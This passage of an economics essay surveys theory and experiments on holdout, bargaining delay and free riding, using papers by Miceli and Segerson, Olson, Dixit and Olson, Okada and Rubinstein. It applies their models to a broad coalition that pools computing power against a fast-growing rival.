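Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, show that the holdout problem arises even under simple assumptions. In their model, a developer needs several plots of land and bargains with the owners one after another. Everyone knows what everything is worth, and each sale is final. In each bargain, the two sides split the gains from agreeing equally.

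Suppose two plots are each worth 100 to their owners. Together they are worth 340 to the developer, but either one alone is worth nothing to the developer. The project would create a gain of 140.

We have to work out the second bargain first, because the first owner will anticipate it. By then the developer has already paid for one plot and cannot get the money back. That plot is worthless to the developer alone, but the two together are worth 340. The second owner gives up 100 by selling, so the two sides split a gain of 240 equally and settle on a price of 220. That leaves the developer only 120 to spend on the first plot. Its owner needs at least 100, so they split the remaining 20 equally and agree on 110. The last owner gains 120, while the first owner and the developer gain 10 each.

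Both owners would therefore like to be last. If the project were worth 280, the second plot would sell for 190, leaving 90 for the first, whose owner will not take less than 100. The developer would never start, and a gain of 80 would be lost.

Suppose *n* owners each value their plot at *R*, and a single plot is worth *v* to the developer. The project goes ahead only if its value is at least *nR* + (2ⁿ − 1 − *n*)(*R* − *v*). The first term is what the land is worth to its owners, and the second is the extra value needed because of holdout. With *R* = 100 and *v* = 0, a project that needs two plots must be worth at least 300, and one that needs three must be worth at least 700. Ten plots, worth 1,000 to their owners, require a project worth at least 102,300. If the developer could get as much value from a single plot, by using or reselling it, as its owner does (*v* = *R*), the second term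 would be zero and every worthwhile project would go ahead.

A coalition member who irrevocably commits computing power before the others have signed is in the same position as the developer. Miceli and Segerson show that the holdout problem disappears if the developer can cancel earlier purchases or buys only an option on each plot. The developer then has nothing to lose when the last owner refuses, and all the parties share the gain equally. In the example, each owner gets about 147 when the project is worth 340, and the project worth 280 also goes ahead.

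These remedies do not help with every refusal. Miceli and Segerson mention Steven Shavell's distinction between strategic holdouts and "honest holdouts", who refuse because they value their land above the price offered. The developer may be unable to tell them apart, but only a strategic holdout is asking for more than the lowest price they would accept.

### Delay with full information

In Miceli and Segerson's model, the project either happens or doesn't, and the talks take no time. Cai (2000), in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, studied how long such talks can last. One player bargains with each of the others in turn and pays in cash on agreement. If the players are patient, agreement may be delayed even though everyone is fully informed, and the delay can grow quickly with the number of players. When there are many, they may never agree.

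In Cai's follow-up, *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (2003), the central player can move back and forth between the others and play them off against each other. The maximum possible delay still grows roughly with the square of the number of players, so doubling the number of players about quadruples it. But the game has several equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), and only some of them involve wasteful delay.

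Cai's central player bargains with the others one at a time, which could itself cause the delay. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2008), in *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity*, modeled a buyer who negotiates with all the sellers together, and found that talks can still break down when the project needs every seller.

A second paper, *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (2009), finds that the outcome depends on whether sellers can see each other's offers. In its model, the buyer needs every seller's object but can quit and make a small gain elsewhere. The objects have no other use. If offers are public, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer offers every seller a price of zero and all but one accept. They accept because one seller is certain to refuse, and if a second refused, the buyer would quit and the sellers would earn nothing. After a delay of one round, the remaining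 seller gets about half the project's value and the buyer keeps the rest.

With secret offers, the buyer gives up immediately. Any seller who expects the others to accept can refuse, become the last one left and collect about half the project's value in the next round. To get everyone to accept in the same round, the buyer would have to pay each of them about that much. Paying two sellers would leave the buyer almost nothing, and paying three would cost more than the project is worth. Buying from all but one seller first doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer would gain by secretly making the last seller an offer at the same time.

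Public offers therefore make a nearly efficient outcome possible, but wasteful equilibria still exist. The nearly efficient outcome also depends on the buyer having an alternative to the deal. If that alternative would gain the buyer nothing, the buyer can't credibly threaten to leave and ends up with almost nothing. Near-efficiency doesn't require an uneven split among the sellers, since other equilibria pay them all equally.

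Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta also consider conditional offers, under which the buyer pays only if every seller agrees. With these offers, the parties can agree immediately on any division of the gain. A coalition whose members have different values could likewise make each pledge of resources binding only once the others have signed. This protects early signers, but every member still has a veto.

### Committing to a minimum demand

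Vetoes can cause delay on their own if members can tie their own hands. A government might announce its minimum terms so publicly that backing down would be humiliating, or send a negotiator with no authority to accept less. The economist Thomas Schelling described such tactics in the 1950s. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model them among several parties who have to divide a fixed gain. Each round has four steps:

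1. Every party announces the smallest share it will accept.
2. Each announcement independently either holds or fails. It fails when events give the party an excuse to back down, such as new data that undercut its case.
3. A party drawn at random proposes a division. Its own commitment lapses.
4. The others vote, and those whose commitments held reject anything below their minimum. If the proposal fails, a new round begins and the gain is worth less.

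Suppose three parties must all agree, each party's commitment holds with probability 40%, and each round of delay shrinks the gain by a tenth. In equilibrium, each party demands about 41% of the gain. If both of the proposer's partners are still committed, they demand 82% between them. That would leave the proposer 18%, less than the equivalent of 29% it can expect by waiting, so the round fails. This happens 16% of the time. If only one partner is committed, that partner gets 41% and the other two parties get 29% each.

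They would do better as a group if they demanded less. If each asked for 35%, the proposer could satisfy both partners and keep 30%, so they would always agree at once. But when one partner's commitment fails, the proposer offers that partner only 30% and keeps the other 5%. The second partner could have claimed that 5% by demanding 40%. Making the higher demand gains the second partner 5% if the first partner's commitment fails and loses 5% if it holds. Since commitments fail 60% of the time, asking for more gains on average, so the parties would not stick to 35%.

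Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity. An efficient one also exists, but only if commitments are reliable enough, because a party that demands too much then usually ends up blocking the deal. The required reliability rises with the size of the group, from 50% for three parties to 92% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. A larger group is more likely to include at least one party that backs down, which makes demanding too much more attractive to the rest.

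When commitments hold less than half the time, the only equilibrium in which all parties make the same demand is the worst one, where they agree only if at most one of the proposer's partners is still committed. The table uses Miettinen and Vanberg's formulas with the same 40% reliability and 10% loss per round.

| Parties who must all agree | Chance of agreement in a round | Average number of rounds | Share of the gain kept |
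|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 1.2 | 98% |
| 5 | 48% | 2.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 7% | 14 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 1,200 | 0.8% |

Meeting more often helps up to a point. When rounds are almost continuous, an efficient equilibrium always exists, because a proposer loses little by refusing an excessive demand and waiting for the next round. But the parties may still settle into an inefficient one. In one such equilibrium, the parties can't agree until one of them gets an excuse to back down, and meeting more often doesn't make that happen sooner. If each of ten parties gets such an excuse about once a year, the average wait is around six weeks. In the harshest equilibrium, several parties would have to back down at the same moment, which almost never happens, so they never agree.

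### Requiring all but one

The delay disappears if the rule requires even one vote fewer than unanimity. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one partner and will choose whichever of the other two demands less. If both demand 40%, either can guarantee being chosen by asking for slightly less. They therefore undercut each other until neither demands more than they could expect by waiting, and the first proposal passes.

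Miettinen and Vanberg prove that this holds for any number of parties and any rule short of unanimity. In the table's example, requiring nineteen votes out of twenty instead of all twenty would cut the average number of rounds from about 1,200 to one. Every party would also expect to gain more at the start, since each has an equal chance of making the proposal or being included.

The improvement is so large partly because, in the model, any division of the gain is better for the group than none, and the party left out just gets nothing. Outvoted principals with different values could end up much worse off than that, as they could under the majority voting discussed earlier. Requiring all but one to agree limits this risk, because a policy that two members find intolerable would still fail.

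The parties also have to adopt the rule first. If that takes unanimous consent, a member who expects to use its veto later can block the change. Miettinen and Vanberg cite Nicole Koenig, who surveyed diplomatic sources and concluded that only six European Union governments supported wider use of majority voting.

The model also assumes that the parties are interchangeable, so any nineteen can produce the whole gain without the twentieth. This assumption matters more for holdout. A voting rule can remove a member's legal right to block a decision, but a member that owns something essential to the project can still refuse to hand it over.

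### Land purchases in the laboratory

Experiments on land assembly test what happens when a buyer needs every seller to agree. Typically, one participant plays the buyer, several others play the sellers, and everyone earns money according to the prices they agree on. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, report that the purchase failed in an average of 9.8% of cases across earlier studies, with rates ranging from 0% to 59.4%. Sellers often asked for more than their land was worth to them, and the talks often ran long.

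In their own, harsher experiment, a buyer negotiated with four sellers for up to five rounds. Each side knew only the range of the other's possible values, and the sellers could discuss tactics by text message. Every extra round cost the buyer five percentage points of its earnings but cost the sellers nothing. A buyer who failed to get all four plots still had to pay for those already bought and could resell them only at a basic market price. These conditions are close to those in Miceli and Segerson's model, where sales are final and single plots are nearly worthless, which leaves the buyer in a weak position against the last seller. Of the 24 negotiations in which a purchase was worthwhile, only half succeeded. Nearly half of all sellers (48%) turned down an offer that would have left them better off, and buyers lost money in 19 of 30 negotiations.

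The main obstacle is sometimes the buyer rather than the seller. Winn and McCarter (2017), in *Who's Holding Out?*, found that participants lost 18.8% of the available surplus when the buyer had no alternative and could not force a sale. Much of the loss came from buyers offering too little, which Winn and McCarter call "buyer holdout". A coalition's organisers can cause delay in the same way if they offer a needed member too small a share, and they may then blame the member for refusing.

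Compulsory purchase did not reduce the loss, which was 19.4%. It saved time, but buyers and sellers spent money trying to influence the official price, and some buyers forced sales of land that was worth more to its owner. Competition worked better than compulsory purchase. When the buyer could turn to a less valuable substitute plot, delay fell by 35.7%, failures almost disappeared and the loss dropped to 10.1%. DeSantis and colleagues describe another experiment, by Carl Kitchens and Alex Roomets, in which offers that took effect only if every seller agreed did about as well as compulsory purchase.

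DeSantis and colleagues also tried a rule that required each seller to name a price, pay tax on it and sell to any buyer who would meet it. Nearly all the sellers (94%) named more than their land was worth to them. Even so, 83% of the worthwhile purchases went through, and the groups captured 92% of the possible gains, compared with 41% without the rule. A computer did the buying in a single round, so nobody could stall or give up.

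An experiment in Mak and Zwick (2024), *Fairness and Transparency in One-to-Many Bargaining with Complementarity*, gave little support to the prediction that the last seller earns more. A buyer needed two items, worth $100 together and nothing apart, and bargained with one seller at a time. After each round there was a 10% chance that the game would end. In theory, the buyer should have bought the first item immediately for about $16 and the second a round later for about $74. But the order of the deals made no significant difference to what a given seller earned. Sellers seemed to think their fair share was a little under half the value of the deal in hand, as if the buyer had nobody else to pay. Once one item was sold, that value was $100 minus the price already paid, so two such shares would leave the buyer about $29. Buyers who obtained both items kept between $27 and $35 on average,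 compared with the roughly $10 that the theory predicted.

The buyers obtained both items in only 40% to 44% of games, against a predicted 90%. Successful buyers needed seven to nine rounds, a delay that put other games at risk of ending before the buyer had both items. Letting the sellers see each other's negotiations made no clear difference. This suggests that openness alone may not be enough, though it doesn't refute Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, whose buyer can make offers to everyone at once.

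A growing rival would give coalition members a reason to settle sooner. *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2011) found, in an experiment with one to four sellers, that making delay costly reduced holdout but left both buyers and sellers with less money. So the threat of falling behind can discourage holdout, yet members can still lose more from the remaining delay than they gain from settling sooner. None of these experiments had more than a handful of sellers, and the participants played for small sums.

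### Who could block a broad coalition

In a coalition that included most of the world, almost no member would be indispensable. A rough test, from Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, is how much the project would be worth without the last seller. If the other sellers' objects would give the buyer more than half the full value, there is an equilibrium, even with secret offers, in which every seller sells at once and the buyer keeps all the gain. No seller can insist on a high price, because the buyer could credibly settle for the smaller project. Below half, holdout becomes a serious danger again.

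The sellers in this model are identical, so the threshold is only a guide when members differ in importance. But among a hundred equal principals, any ninety-nine hold 99% of the resources, so no single principal can hold out for much unless the last 1% makes an extraordinary difference. And if blocs the size of the rival are enough, as in Taylor's proof, a bloc can replace a member that holds out with another of similar size.

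The exceptions are members who own something that others can't quickly replace. Energy suppliers probably have the least power to hold out, because power plants have many owners in many countries. The owner of a particular grid connection may block one data centre, but the coalition can build elsewhere. Makers of advanced chips have more power, because there are few of them and new factories take years to build. How much more depends on how fast the rival is growing. In an ordinary market, buyers could wait four years for a replacement factory. But if the ratio of the rival's resources to everyone else's doubles every year, it will be sixteen times as high by the time that factory opens, so the owner of the existing one can demand much more for agreeing.

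The owner of a leading AI model can demand at most what its lead is worth. If the next best model is a few months behind, the coalition can refuse an excessive price and use that model instead, accepting a few months' disadvantage. The coalition would find it much harder to do without the owner if the leading model sped up work on its own successor enough to widen the lead.

An owner of something essential may also be able to sell it to the rival. Suppose a chip maker's output is worth 30 to the coalition and the rival will pay 20. The maker then has good reason to refuse anything below 20. A deal is still possible at any price between 20 and 30, and a high price only moves wealth from the other members to the maker. But the two sides may spend a long time arguing over how to split the remaining 10, or the coalition may mistake a real outside offer for a bluff and lose the chips to the rival.

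Governments can sometimes force a company in their territory to sell. Winn and McCarter's results suggest that a forced sale may waste as much as the holdout would have, though a government facing a fast-growing rival might accept the waste to save time. Nobody has similar power over a state, so a country that contains most of the world's advanced chip factories would be harder to overrule than the companies that own them.

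Some agreements can't work without certain members. If a coalition decides to sell no advanced chips to the rival, a single large maker that keeps selling could undo much of the effect, so each such maker has a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule. The same applies to any limit that works only if everyone capable of breaking it complies.

The coalition can usually buy off an indispensable owner who only wants a larger share. An owner who objects to what the coalition plans to do with its resources is an honest holdout in Shavell's sense, and more money may not help. The coalition would then have to change its plans or find a substitute.

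A broad coalition could avoid asking for everyone's consent by bargaining first with the few owners it can't replace and letting the rest join under a rule that doesn't require unanimity. The number of irreplaceable owners would still matter, because on the table's figures delay would lose 2% of the gain with three of them and more than half with ten.

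## Free riding: Olson's logic and the choice to stay out

A broad coalition can do without almost any single member, so free riding is easier than holding out. Free riding also needs no private information, so it can stop a group from acting even when everyone knows exactly what everyone else would gain.

### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson set out the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many writers had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics traces this assumption through theories of labour unions, pressure groups and class conflict.

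Olson started with benefits that reach every member of a group, including those who did nothing to produce them. Suppose a hundred principals could fund a shared defence against the rival, and each dollar spent on it brings $10 of benefits, spread evenly. If everyone contributes $1, everyone ends up $9 better off. But a principal gets back only ten cents from its own dollar, and it shares in the benefits of the others' spending whether or not it contributes. It therefore does better by keeping its money, and if all hundred reason this way, nobody pays.

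The principals in this example free ride because each would prefer someone else to pay, not because their values differ. They all want the same defence. Members of a unified rival would each spend the dollar at once, because they care about the total, and spending the dollar raises it by $9.

Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones. In a group of three, the same dollar would return $3.33 to whoever spent it, so each member would contribute without any agreement. As the group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and the chance that anyone gains enough to act alone falls. Organising the members also costs more.

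A group can escape the problem if at least one member has a large enough stake to gain by paying the whole cost. Olson called such a group "privileged". A principal that received 30% of the benefit would get back $3 for each dollar it spent, so it would fund the defence by itself. Many real groups solve shared problems through one member's action, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's study *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*. This is also the fastest solution, since it requires no bargaining. But the large member stops spending when the next dollar would return less than a dollar to it, even if the others would still gain a lot from more spending.

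Large groups without such a member need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations have sold members cheap insurance. A coalition might offer its members computing power that outsiders cannot buy.

### Do larger groups really achieve less?

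Olson claimed that a larger group falls further short of what would be best for it, and that it achieves less in absolute terms. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, dispute the second claim. In their model, groups lobby against each other for a prize. The prize may be something every member of the winning group enjoys in full, such as a policy, something they must divide, such as money, or a mixture of the two.

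The result depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. If doubling a member's effort at least quadruples its cost, larger groups are more effective even when they must divide the prize. If the cost rises more slowly, larger groups are still more effective when every member can enjoy a large enough part of the prize in full.

A simplified calculation, without the competing groups, shows why. Suppose effort *x* costs a member *x*²/2, so the marginal cost is *x*. Each member works until the marginal cost equals their own benefit from another unit of effort. If each unit earns 1 for the group to divide equally among *n* members, each member supplies 1/*n*, and the total is 1 whatever the group's size. If each unit earns 1 for every member, each supplies 1 and the total is *n*. In both cases, a larger group does at least as much as a smaller one. Olson's first claim still holds, because in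 the second case the group would do best if each member supplied *n*. A group of ten supplies a tenth of what would be best for it, and a group of a hundred supplies a hundredth.

Success against a rival depends on absolute effort, so Esteban and Ray weaken the case that a broad coalition must lose. How much they weaken it depends on how the members value their resources. Giving up the first 1% of one's computing power may hardly hurt, while giving up a fifth of it hurts a lot, and this kind of increase favours large groups. If a principal values every unit of its resources equally, its first contribution hurts as much as any later one, and Olson's pessimism applies in full.

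Field evidence does not support a simple rule about size either. *Group Size and Collective Action* compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that jointly guard their community forests, and found that medium-sized villages were much more successful at this than small or large ones.

### What a coalition can keep for its members

A value-diverse coalition produces some benefits that outsiders share and some that it can reserve for members. If the coalition restrains the rival, for instance by persuading chip makers not to supply it, every other principal benefits, including those that refused to help. This is a pure case of Olson's free-rider problem. If the members pool resources to build a data centre or train a model, they can refuse outsiders access, so a principal that wants the gains has a reason to join.

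Free riding should therefore damage restraint more than pooling. Pooling also partly solves the problem of free riding on restraint, because access to the pooled resources can be the selective incentive for members to do their share. But pooling has some benefits that the coalition can't withhold from outsiders, because a larger coalition that keeps up with the rival also protects them from a world that the rival dominates.

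### Deciding whether to come to the table

The Coase theorem suggests that people who could all gain from a deal will meet and make one. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that truly voluntary bargaining has two stages. Each party first decides alone whether to take part. Those who take part then bargain without friction and reach the agreement that is best for them as a group, while the others contribute nothing.

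Suppose ten principals would each gain 10 from a measure that restrains the rival and costs 54 in total. Six participants are enough to fund it, because it is worth 60 to them. If exactly six take part, each pays 9 and comes out 1 ahead, while the four outsiders gain 10 each. None of the six wants to leave, because the other five would then drop the measure, which is worth only 50 to them. No outsider wants to join and pay for something it already gets. The measure goes ahead, so the outcome is efficient, though very unequal.

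The principals also need a way to decide which six take part, since all of them would rather stay out. Suppose they have none, and each joins with the same probability, set so that joining and staying out leave a principal equally well off on average. At least six then join only 0.16% of the time. At the same cost per head, the chance of success is 4% for a group of five and 37% for a group of three. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) summarises the general result that the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows.

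Dixit and Olson also find that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome. In the example, this can happen if taking part costs each principal 1.2 in staff time. A group of six is then no longer worthwhile, because each member would gain only 1 from the deal. A group of seven would cover the cost, but it isn't stable, because any one member could stay away and the other six, having already spent their 1.2 each, would still gain by going ahead. So nobody takes part, and a total cost of about 7 prevents a measure with a net value of 46.

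In larger groups, a much smaller burden is enough to make principals stay out. When a group is only just large enough to act, each participant gains less than the measure's value to it divided by the number taking part. If a thousand principals have to take part, each gains less than a thousandth of what the measure is worth to it, and the time spent in a short meeting could be worth more than that. Dixit and Olson conclude that restoring efficiency takes a kind of coercion.

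### The electricity cable

Defenders of the Coase theorem can reply that these examples break its first condition, clear rights, because nobody can exclude the outsiders. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) therefore studies goods whose owners can exclude others, and finds that people still free ride.

The example is an island with two houses and no electricity, based on a house one author had rented in the Stockholm archipelago. The neighbour there wanted a cable, but the landlord would not contribute. In the example, a high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy together, they choose the better cable, which leaves 48 − 32 = 16 to share, or 8 each.

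Suppose family A refuses to take part. Family B can buy a cable alone and keep A off it, but once B has the cable, it gains by selling A access. If they split the value of access equally, A pays B 12 for access to the good cable or 10 for access to the cheap one. B then nets 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. A ends up with 10, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

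| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 8 each | A gets 5, B gets 10 |
| A stays out | A gets 10, B gets 5 | 0 each |

Each family wants the other to pay. If one gives in, together they lose only 1 of the possible gain of 16, and the main effect is on how the gain is divided. If both refuse, they have no electricity. When each family chooses at random, with odds that make giving in and refusing equally good, both refuse about 8% of the time, and they lose 11% of the possible gain on average.

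The right to exclude doesn't protect B because B has no reason to use that right once it has paid for the cable. A coalition that had built a data centre with spare capacity would be in the same position. It could threaten to keep latecomers out, but would earn more by letting them in for a fee.

Ellingsen and Paltseva extend the example to larger groups, in which the quality of the shared good depends on how much the members invest. Ten identical parties decide at the same moment whether to join, and those who stay out can bargain for access later. If outsiders keep half the value of access, all ten join. If outsiders keep three-quarters, only four join, and the quality is 55% of the best level, but the total gain is still about 80% of the maximum.

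Recruiting members one at a time works badly even when the later bargain over access is evenly balanced. The founder has to offer each recruit at least what that recruit could get by staying out. Each new member improves the good, which makes staying out more attractive, so the founder has to offer the next recruit more. In the ten-party case, the founder signs up just one other party, and the good's quality is 60% of the best level. This loss shrinks towards zero as outsiders lose the power to bargain for access on good terms.

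A coalition could try to fix a high price for latecomers in its founding rules. Ellingsen and Paltseva doubt that this would solve the problem, because outsiders could commit just as firmly to paying little. They also mention a gentler remedy, in which the family that stays out leaves behind a binding promise to contribute. If family A could promise 1.5 towards a high-quality cable, B would buy it and end up with 5.5, and A would have 10.5. This outcome is efficient, but A still gains by staying away. Whether such promises solve the problem in general remains open.

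The two-party case may be less worrying than the cable suggests. In a later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen let the parties write contracts about any action they might take. Two parties then always reach an efficient outcome in the equilibria the paper considers. When there are more than two parties and participation is voluntary, some situations have no efficient equilibrium of that kind, because parties stay out of the contract to benefit from what the others agree. Joint ownership of important assets can help, since a party can't withhold an asset it doesn't own alone.

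### Free riding in the laboratory

People free ride less than these models predict. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran the two-stage game with real participants. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's theory implies, especially when they were large. This is encouraging for a broad coalition, because the theory predicts the least efficiency in large groups. Letting participants talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome.

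McEvoy's experiment in *Not It* suggests that coalitions form much less often when joining costs more. People in groups of ten chose whether to join a coalition or opt out, and saw each other's decisions in real time. If too few joined, nobody paid. The coalition formed in 96% of rounds when it needed three members, but in only 62% when contributing cost more and it needed six. In both cases, its members would have gained.

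The order of decisions also changed. In theory, participants should rush to opt out, leaving the slowest to join and pay. Most of the first decisions were to opt out in the expensive version but to join in the cheap one. Since nobody paid unless enough others joined, the rules resembled the conditional pledges that protect early signers from holdout. Such pledges do not reduce the temptation to let others join, which is strongest when members have to give up a lot, as they would if they pooled a large part of their resources.

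### Reopening the talks

A free rider gains only if the others go ahead without it. In *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, Okada (2022) asks why the others should go ahead if they can refuse and reopen negotiations with everyone.

In Okada's example, three players each have one unit of money. Every unit a player puts into a common project pays 0.6 to each of the three. They end up with 1 each if nobody contributes and 1.8 each if everyone does. If only one stays out, the free rider ends up with 2.2 and the contributors with 1.2 each.

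That outcome leaves room for another deal, since the three together have 4.6 when they could have 5.4. If they reopen the talks and share the missing 0.8 equally, the contributors have about 1.47 each and the free rider has about 2.47. The contributors can do better by refusing to sign anything while the third player is absent, because each player can expect 1.8 if the talks restart with nobody committed. Once the third player realises this, it no longer expects to gain by staying out.

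Okada proves that if the chance of talks ending after any given round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Okada also proves that, once a coalition has started, at least one outsider joins in every round, so everyone joins within as many rounds as there are parties, unless the talks end first. This second result holds for any chance of ending, provided that each extra member increases what the group can achieve together. It covers every equilibrium in which the parties do not randomise and respond only to the current state of the talks.

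A rival whose growth compounds could end the talks, because the coalition may eventually be too weak to be worth forming. If the chance of the talks ending this way is *ε* per round and *n* parties have to join, Okada's second result implies that all *n* will join with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Parties | 1% chance of ending per round | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 81% |
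| 10 | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

These are minimum figures, and the real chance is higher if several parties join in the same round. They also depend on how long a round takes. If the window has a 10% chance of closing each year, its chance of closing during a round is 10% with annual rounds and just under 1% with monthly ones.

When time for a deal is running out, the other members also find it harder to refuse to sign without the free rider. In the three-player example, refusing earns each of the other two 1.8 if the talks continue but only 1 if they end. Signing earns each of them 1.47 if the talks continue and 1.2 if they end. They do better by refusing only while the chance of the talks ending is below 62.5%. If they would instead get nothing when the talks end, because the rival would take everything from a group without an agreement,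 that limit drops to about 22%. Members who fear having no coalition are therefore more willing to accept an incomplete one, which makes it safer to stay out. A known deadline has the same effect, since nobody can threaten to restart the talks after the final round. Okada notes that when the talks are sure to end after one round, typically only a small group takes part.

The second result also requires membership to be binding. If members can leave, the parties may settle into an inefficient coalition and repeat it indefinitely. States can usually withdraw from treaties, and Okada relies on morals, politics and public opinion to keep them from leaving.

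*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) studies countries that can't bind themselves beyond the current period. Patient countries can still reach a large and lasting agreement, usually after a series of small ones that soon collapse. Members abandon a weak agreement because they might be free riders in the next one, and at worst they join another short-lived failure. They keep a strong agreement only if they doubt that another would form quickly. This model fits the record better than more pessimistic ones. The paper cites a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements concluded between 1800 and 2018, including amendments and protocols. But success in the model depends on patience and on time for several failures, and a fast-growing rival allows less of both.

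### Firms that would all gain by automating less

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a current problem that only a coalition of everyone would solve. In their model, firms in one industry choose how many of their workers to replace with AI. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products, so every layoff reduces demand. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in labour costs but, with *N* firms, bears only 1/*N* of the lost demand, while its competitors bear the rest. Even if all the firms foresee the result, each automates more than is best for them as a group, and the workers lose as well.

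Suppose there are ten firms. With the paper's illustrative values, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, and each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35% of the wage. Automation also becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. The table shows profits relative to a world without automation, as a percentage of a firm's original wage bill.

| Firms that cooperate | Tasks each member automates | Member's extra profit | Outsider's extra profit |
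|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2% |
| 3 | 59.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 38.5% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 6.1% | – |

A firm outside the coalition automates 66.5% of its tasks whatever the others do. If nine firms cooperate, the tenth earns 10.0% by staying out but would earn only 6.1% by joining. This incentive breaks up every coalition of more than three firms, even if members can bind themselves at no cost. Karp and Sakamoto report the same limit of three for a standard pollution game with costs of a similar form. Although the firms all want profit and have no moral disagreements, they would get only a small part of what they could gain together.

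Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see further obstacles beyond each firm's free choice to join. Competitors can't easily observe how much a firm has automated, so they can't write a contract about it. A firm gains by breaking its word, and since automation is hard to reverse, later punishment can't undo it. The model supports an argument about incentives more than a forecast. It assumes that displaced workers do not recover their full income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

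The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms. A government can impose this tax because it can demand payroll records and audit purchases. Between states, the nearest substitute is to penalise those who stay out. Karp and Sakamoto cite the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2015 that climate agreements might need trade sanctions. A coalition could also deny outsiders access to its markets or computing power, which would apply Olson's selective incentive to countries. The penalty works only while outsiders need the coalition's markets more than the rival's, so it weakens as the rival grows.

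## Strategic delay: why parties who will agree still wait

Parties who eventually reach an agreement can still lose a great deal before they do. Part of the loss comes from strategic delay, the time they spend holding out for better terms. Such delay is hard to explain, because parties who can foresee the eventual deal would do better to sign it now.

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) gave this puzzle its standard form. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which stands for whatever they can gain together, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. Suppose the pie loses a tenth of its value each round, and let *x* be the share a proposer can get. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets *x* of a pie worth 0.9. The current proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*x* and keeps 1 − 0.9*x*. Every proposer faces the same situation,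 so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, which gives 52.6%. The other player accepts the remaining 47.4% at once, since refusing would earn no more.

A player who loses more by waiting gets a smaller share, but the players still agree immediately. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that the shrinking pie can also represent a risk that the talks end for good. For risk-neutral players, losing a tenth of the pie each round is equivalent to facing a 10% chance each round of losing all of it.

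Rubinstein's players know each other's costs, can propose any division and have the same expectations about how the talks would continue. Economists have explained delay by dropping one or another of these assumptions.

### Waiting to prove a claim

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information must prevent some worthwhile trades between a buyer and a seller, assuming that a missed trade is final. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1993 that if the two can keep negotiating, they can eventually make every worthwhile trade. McAfee points out that this leaves them no better off overall, because they lose through delay what they would otherwise have lost through missed trades.

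Delay can make a claim credible when words cannot, because those with the most to gain from a deal lose the most by waiting. Suppose joining a coalition is worth either 100 or 60 to a principal, and only the principal knows which. The organiser asks for a contribution of 80 now or 50 later. A principal who values joining at 100 gains 20 by paying now. Claiming the lower value and waiting would bring a gain of 50, less whatever is lost to the delay. The organiser can trust the claim only if the delay shrinks gains to 40% of their original size, because pretending then gains no more than 20 either. A principal who values joining at 60 has to wait just as long, and gains 4 instead of 10.

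If the pie halves every year, it takes about 16 months to shrink to 40% of its original size, compared with less than five months if it halves every 3.6 months. The deal loses 60% of its value in both cases, because the size of the loss makes the claim believable. A faster rival therefore shortens this wait without changing the loss.

### A war of attrition over a shrinking pie

Parties may also wait to outlast each other. In a war of attrition, each holds out for the better of two deals, and the first to give way gets the worse one. For example, two equally placed blocs might want to pool their resources, with 40% of the pie going to the first to give way and 60% to the other. The pie shrinks continuously at rate *g*, which is about 0.69 a year if the pie halves every year.

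At each moment, a bloc can give way and take its 40%, or hold out a little longer. If it holds out for a short time *dt*, it loses 0.4*g* *dt*, because the share it could have had is shrinking. But if the other bloc gives way at rate *λ*, it also has a chance of *λ* *dt* of gaining the extra 20%, for an expected gain of 0.2*λ* *dt*. If the expected gain were larger than the loss, neither bloc would ever give way, and if it were smaller, both would do so immediately. The gain and loss balance only if 0.2*λ* = 0.4*g*, so each bloc gives way at rate 2*g*.

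Either party can end the contest, so it ends at rate 4*g*, after an average wait of 1/(4*g*). On average, 4*g*/(4*g* + *g*), or 80%, of the pie survives and 20% is lost, whatever the value of *g*.

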